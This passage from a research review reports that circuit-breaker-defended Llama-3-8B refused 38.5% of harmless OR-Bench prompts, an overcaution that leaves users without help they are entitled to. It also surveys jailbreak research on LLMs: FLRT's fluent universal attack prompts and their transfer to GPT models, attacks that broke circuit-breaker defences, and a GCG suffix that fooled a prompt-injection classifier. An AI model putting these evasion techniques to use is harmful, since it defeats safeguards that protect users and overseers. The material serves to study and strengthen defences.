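On the three models used in the search, the prompt worked for 88 to 90 per cent of requests it had not been optimised on, with an average perplexity of 118. GCG's universal suffix reached 84 per cent on Llama-2, with a more lenient grader and far less natural text. On Phi-3, the prompt unexpectedly did worse on the ten training requests than on new ones. Thompson and Sklar suspect that those ten were by chance harder than average. If the true rate were 88 per cent, a random set of ten requests would give a result this low about one time in forty.

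The prompt has far lower perplexity than GCG's suffixes, but a person would still notice it at once. It opens with a garbled instruction, describes a gathering storm, distant galaxies and repeating patterns, then states the request and ends with scrambled directions about formatting. Thompson and Sklar say they don't know what to make of the "long poetic journey".

They did test which parts mattered, by deleting text and measuring success on Llama-2 again:

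| Version of the prompt | Success on new requests |
|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 90% |
| Text before the request cut after the storm begins | 76% |
| Text before the request cut to its opening words | 54% |
| No text before the request | 43% |
| No text after the request | 1% |

The short passage after the request is essential, and the long one before it roughly doubles the success rate. Thompson and Sklar guess that the formatting directions match the style in which their toxified models tend to answer, and that the open brackets after the request confuse the context or give the model a fictional pretext for answering. The search optimised the two passages to work together, so the deletions don't prove that an attack needs text on both sides of the request. A search restricted to a suffix might have found a better suffix, as GCG's universal suffix suggests.

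### Transfer to other models

When transferred to other models, the universal prompt worked for 69 per cent of requests on GPT-3.5-turbo, 12 to 15 per cent on three versions of GPT-4, and 3 per cent on Llama-3-8B. The GPT-4 figures may overstate the prompt's effect, because Thompson and Sklar give no success rate for the same requests without it. Zou and colleagues had found that an earlier GPT-4 complied with 8 per cent of requests without an adversarial prompt, under their own grading. Prompts optimised directly against Llama-3-8B succeeded 93 per cent of the time, so its low transfer rate doesn't mean that it was generally robust.

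GCG's unreadable suffixes had transferred to GPT-4 at least as well as FLRT's prompt. One suffix from Zou and colleagues succeeded on 47 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent to GPT-4, and trying several suffixes per request raised these rates to 87 and 47 per cent. The model versions and graders again differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little support to Zhu and colleagues' claim that readable prompts transfer better. A long search may also have made FLRT's prompt transfer less well. This happened to GCG's suffixes when the search ran too long and fitted them too closely to the source models, and Thompson and Sklar did not report how well an earlier version of their prompt transferred.

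Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied transfer more systematically. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each from 20 open models. A prompt's strength on a model was the average rating of its ten replies. To measure how similar two models were, they recorded each model's activations for 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for every prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations:

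similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

The measure depends only on which prompts each model represents as alike, so it works for models of different sizes. Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. Strength was always a good predictor when the models were very similar. Some dissimilar pairs also showed good transfer, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

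They also tested whether increasing the similarity would improve transfer. They fine-tuned a source model on the target model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the source model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. For one pair of models, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, prompts that were strong on the source model transferred better after the fine-tuning, including new ones they made with GCG. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, though fine-tuning may have changed the source model in other relevant ways.

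Angell and colleagues also call this distillation, but they change the source model's weights, using harmless replies from the target, so that attacks on the source will also work on the target. FLRT changes only the prompt, using harmful replies from a toxified copy of the victim, to jailbreak the victim itself.

Angell and colleagues' findings suggest an explanation for the 69 per cent on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT, which is similar to how Angell and colleagues made a source model resemble its target. Zou and colleagues had already suggested that this explained GCG's success on OpenAI's models, and Vicuna was also one of the source models for FLRT's universal prompt. The failure on Llama-3 is harder to explain. The prompt was strong on all three source models, so their low similarity to Llama-3 is an obvious possible cause, but Thompson and Sklar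 did not measure it. Angell and colleagues also predict which prompts are most likely to transfer between two models, and a model with stronger safety training could refuse most of those prompts however similar it was to the source.

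## What later tests show about the method and about safety training

Shortly before posting *FLRT* in July 2024, Thompson and Sklar tried its activation-matching attack on a new defence called circuit breakers and published the results as *Breaking Circuit Breakers*.

### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to open its reply with a refusal. If an attack gets past that opening, the model can still write the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this ability in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their training alters the model's internal activations so that its processing breaks down once it begins a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

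The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful replies without the requests that led to them, because a request would trigger the model's existing refusal and hide the activations that need changing. The other contains ordinary conversations and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. If h_old is the original model's activations on a text and h_new those of the model in training, the loss is

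L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + c₂ · ‖h_new − h_old‖

with the first term computed on harmful text and the second on ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the first term turns the activations on harmful text away from their old direction, while the second term holds the activations on ordinary text in place. Over the course of training, c₁ falls to half its starting value and c₂ rises from zero to meet it.

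On the HarmBench set of harmful requests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate against Llama-3-8B from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, across nine attacks and a condition with no attack. GCG's success rate fell from 44.5 to 2.5 per cent. The rate for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, fell from 84.9 to 3.3 per cent. Token forcing tries to make the model write such a start itself, so the defence seemed to have solved the underlying problem. Scores on a standard test of conversation hardly changed.

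### The July 2024 test

Thompson and Sklar's activation-matching attack broke the defended model easily, even when the search also had to keep the prompt fluent. The attack targets what the defence's training had changed, the model's activations on harmful replies, by searching for a prompt that moves them towards those of a model that complies. In what they call initial experiments, Thompson and Sklar showed that such prompts exist, but they didn't give a success rate to compare with the 3.8 per cent.

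Thompson and Sklar found that a simpler attack also worked. They forced the reply to begin with the first step of a numbered list instead of "Sure, here are", and called the result a moderate vulnerability. They wrote that every attack in the original evaluation relied on token forcing, which is true of GCG but not of the attacks written by people or by other language models.

One critic objected online that they had chosen the opening using a single request and tested it on that same request. The critic added that someone has to write a plausible first step for each request, and that developers could easily train models to resist such openings. Thompson, posting as tbenthompson, replied that this was only the fourth opening he had tried, and that he had seen no model come close to resisting the full range of possible openings. The critic conceded not knowing how well such training would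 generalise, but asked how much harder the defence makes attacks. The critic would consider it a very strong result for the defence if GCG needed four times as many runs per success and hand-picked openings as well.

One working prompt is enough to disprove a claim that a defence stops all attacks, but it shows little about how much effort an attack takes. Writing openings also takes less effort than the critic assumed, because in FLRT the toxified model writes one for each request automatically.

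### Refusals of harmless requests

Thompson and Sklar also found that the defended model refused many prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that language models wrote to sound toxic. Zou, Phan and colleagues had reported a much smaller effect on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, so Thompson also checked 200 WildChat prompts.

| Model | Refusals on OR-Bench | Refusals on WildChat |
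|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 38.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 20% |

The WildChat increase was seven prompts out of 200. After reading the prompts that at least one model had refused, Thompson concluded that most of these refusals had little to do with toxicity. Some models declined to write about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, and the grader sometimes counted an ordinary answer as a refusal. He considered OR-Bench a better test of a defence because it concentrates on prompts near the line between harmful and harmless. WildChat gives a more realistic idea of how often an ordinary user would notice the difference.

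Thompson suspected that the defended model reacted to individual words. For example, it refused a plea for help with Covid that ended "without breaking the law". Another commenter replied that it also refused harmful requests that contained no such words, including some in French, so word-matching can't be the whole explanation. Others saw little harm in refusing suspicious phrasing. Thompson answered that deciding which requests to refuse is separate from deciding how hard it should be to get around a refusal. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to make a model seem harder to get around, so part of the defence's measured gain may come from extra caution. He still called the work "a major step forward in adversarial defense" and thought it generalised better than most defences he had seen.

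Other researchers soon found a different weakness in the defended Llama-3-8B. Zou, Phan and colleagues had tested the model against an attack that adjusts the numerical vectors representing the prompt's tokens, without having to turn them back into text. The attack succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time. Three simple changes to it, including a different optimiser, reduced the model's robustness to zero without any tuning, so the earlier figure reflected a weak version of the attack. Nobody can type such vectors into a chat window, and Zou, Phan and colleagues had themselves called the threat unrealistically strong, but they had included it to represent the worst case.

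### Testing the teacher separately

In 2026 Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether using a toxified model improves an attack by itself, with Google's open model Gemma-3-12B. They changed one element at a time in a standard attack, which uses a variant of GCG to search for a 20-token suffix that forces a stock affirmative opening. They ran each version on 15 harmful requests with three random starts, which produced 45 suffixes. To measure how well the suffixes generalised, they added each one to 100 new requests and averaged an automatic grader's scores.

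Matching the probabilities of a jailbroken copy of Gemma raised the median score to more than 1.5 times that of the standard attack. Forcing the first 20 tokens of the jailbroken copy's reply, without matching any probabilities, gave a similar gain. The probability-matching version also used a reply from that copy, so most of its advantage probably came from the better target text. This fits the earlier point that matching a very confident teacher is much the same as token forcing.

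The test supports using a toxified model more than it supports distillation, and it leaves much of FLRT untested. Ben-Tov and Sharif's teacher was an existing public version of Gemma with an internal direction associated with refusal removed, whereas Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned theirs on harmful replies. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not try the readability penalties or matching activations, the version of FLRT that broke circuit breakers. Their suffixes were also much shorter than many of FLRT's prompts.

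An appendix tests clamping, which stops the search from working on target tokens that are already likely enough. Clamping did slightly worse than the standard attack when suffixes were made on one request. When they were made on ten requests at once, clamping reached about 1.5 times the standard attack's median, and targets from the jailbroken copy reached about 2.9 times. Clamping may matter more with ten requests because there are more easy tokens to waste effort on, but these figures come from only seven runs per version.

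For their other main result, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models, using the same token-forcing loss and the same limit on computation. Methods that reached a lower loss also produced more successful attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation compares averages over many runs, so it is consistent with Thompson and Sklar's complaint that token forcing produced some prompts with a loss near zero that still failed. A better search method succeeds more often overall, even though some individual prompts get the forced opening and then a refusal. The correlation doesn't measure how the choice of target text affects success, but the jailbroken copy's reply was a better target.

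The comparison did not include FLRT's search, but it found that a method that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG. FLRT may therefore have lost little performance by taking new tokens from a language model instead of using gradients to choose them.

### A weaker result in automated auditing

In August 2026, Skapars and Manino tried FLRT on a different task, helping developers find rare harmful behaviour that could occur in ordinary conversations. An auditing model plays the user in 100 invented scenarios, and a judge rates how strongly the tested model shows the behaviour, lowering the rating if the user's messages ask for it directly. In the main experiment, the tested model was Qwen3.5-4B and the behaviour was encouraging self-harm. The percentages are average ratings, not shares of conversations.

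| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| BEAST | 31.7% |
| FLRT | 33.5% |
| Best of eight conversations | 51.0% |
| Skapars and Manino's own method | 100% |

FLRT and BEAST performed too similarly to distinguish, and both did worse than running the conversation eight times and keeping the best result. Skapars and Manino conclude that FLRT's more computationally intensive objective has no advantage over BEAST when BEAST uses the same amount of computation by searching more.

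This is a fair test of FLRT as a low-compute auditing tool, but a poor test of the 2024 attack. Skapars and Manino wanted a method that needed no training and no access to weights or gradients, so they used a gradient-free version and replaced the toxified model with a copy of Qwen instructed to show the behaviour. They also switched off both readability penalties, partly to save computation. Their search used six rounds of eight candidates and two restarts, compared with 1,400 rounds in Thompson and Sklar's main experiment. The time limit allowed roughly ten seconds per message, while the original attack took 15 minutes per prompt. Repeated sampling also had an advantage because it could choose among finished conversations using the judge's own ratings, whereas FLRT relied on a substitute goal.

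While tuning their version, Skapars and Manino found that distillation worked best with token forcing added at half the weight of the distillation term. This gives some support to Thompson and Sklar's choice to combine the two. Skapars and Manino also found that the messages FLRT and BEAST produced were still easy to tell from real users' messages.

### Implications for safety training

Safety training uses examples to teach a model to refuse, and an attacker can search for inputs unlike any of them. In Zou, Phan and colleagues' test, Llama-3-8B complied with 12.4 per cent of HarmBench requests without an attack and 44.5 per cent under GCG. FLRT had a success rate of over 90 per cent on the same model, though on different requests, which suggests that a stronger search would have found more failures. A low compliance rate without an attack is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist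 a determined attacker.

Training a model against a known attack may not protect it from other attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues give figures for three versions of Mistral-7B, including one its developers had trained to resist GCG. In the PAIR attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Training against GCG | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
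| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |

The model trained against GCG resisted GCG best, but PAIR still worked on it most of the time. That model had a different training history, so the comparison is not exact. Circuit breakers were much better at resisting attacks they had not been trained on, until Thompson and Sklar changed the attack's goal. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences that stop existing attacks fail against new ones designed to beat them.

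Standard tests have been slow to reflect this. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes an evaluation with 27 attacks on each of 240 requests, but GCG is the only white-box attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that benchmarks that omit stronger search methods and better targets can give a false sense of security. Adding a target written by a jailbroken copy of the model would be an easy improvement, since it changes only the text that the attack tries to make the model produce.

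Readable attacks also make perplexity filters less useful. Thompson had predicted that such filters would soon force attackers to write more fluently. Thompson and Sklar found that a heavier fluency penalty makes the attack weaker, so a filter still hinders attackers. But a developer who relies on the filter alone has no protection once a search can find prompts that pass it and still work.

### The case for white-box testing

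In 2024, Thompson and Sklar thought black-box attacks were roughly as effective as white-box ones. They expected this to change as developers fixed the vulnerabilities that were easy to find, and argued that developers would then need white-box searches to find the rest. Developers can run these searches because they have their models' weights. A short search can also strengthen a prompt written by a person or another model.

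Ben-Tov and Sharif's results give this mixed support. Starting the search from a handwritten instruction more than doubled the standard attack's median score, though results varied more between runs. But a longer handwritten template scored 72 per cent on Gemma-3-12B with no useful suffix, and optimising a suffix for single requests added at most about six points. A developer testing a model like this would do well to try known handwritten attacks before running a search.

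Thompson gave other reasons for making the prompts instead of simply fine-tuning the model to comply. The prompts can serve as examples in defensive training and help researchers find vulnerable parts of the model. He also hoped that attacks on the middle layers would depend more on meaning than on exact wording, and so transfer better between models and be more useful for training defences. Neither the 2024 paper nor the later tests included training a model on FLRT's prompts, so their value for defensive training is still a conjecture.

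### Newer defences

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, did use prompts from attacks in training, though they found them with a different method. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about a request before answering. They first trained it briefly on reasoning examples, then attacked it to collect prompts that targeted its weaknesses. In the second stage of training, these prompts made up about two fifths of the pool of harmful requests, and the model earned rewards for safe replies to harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones.

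When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful requests, the model's reasoning deteriorated and it began to refuse harmless requests too, a problem Thompson and Sklar had also found with circuit breakers. Kim and colleagues therefore took half of the harmless training requests from OR-Bench. They report that, on models with about 8 billion parameters, their method balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than circuit breakers did. They also report that their models resisted GCG and PAIR better than similar models without reasoning.

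The GCG result needs some caution, because reasoning makes this kind of search harder, and a failed search doesn't show that no working prompt exists. Kim and colleagues aimed the attack at the start of the model's reasoning, trying to get a harmful answer instead of the reasoning, because aiming at the answer that follows it would have taken too much computation. FLRT would face the same difficulty, since it scores the first tokens of a fixed target and a reasoning model may write a long and variable passage before its answer.

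Developers can also place a separate classifier in front of a model to screen its inputs. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a popular one from Meta that detects prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads). They used GCG on 50 such messages to find a single piece of text that makes the classifier label them as harmless, and it worked on the vast majority of 1,953 new ones. Their search in this test had no readability term and produced gibberish, so a perplexity filter next to the classifier might well have caught the text. Getting past both would take a search that also accounts for readability, as FLRT's does.
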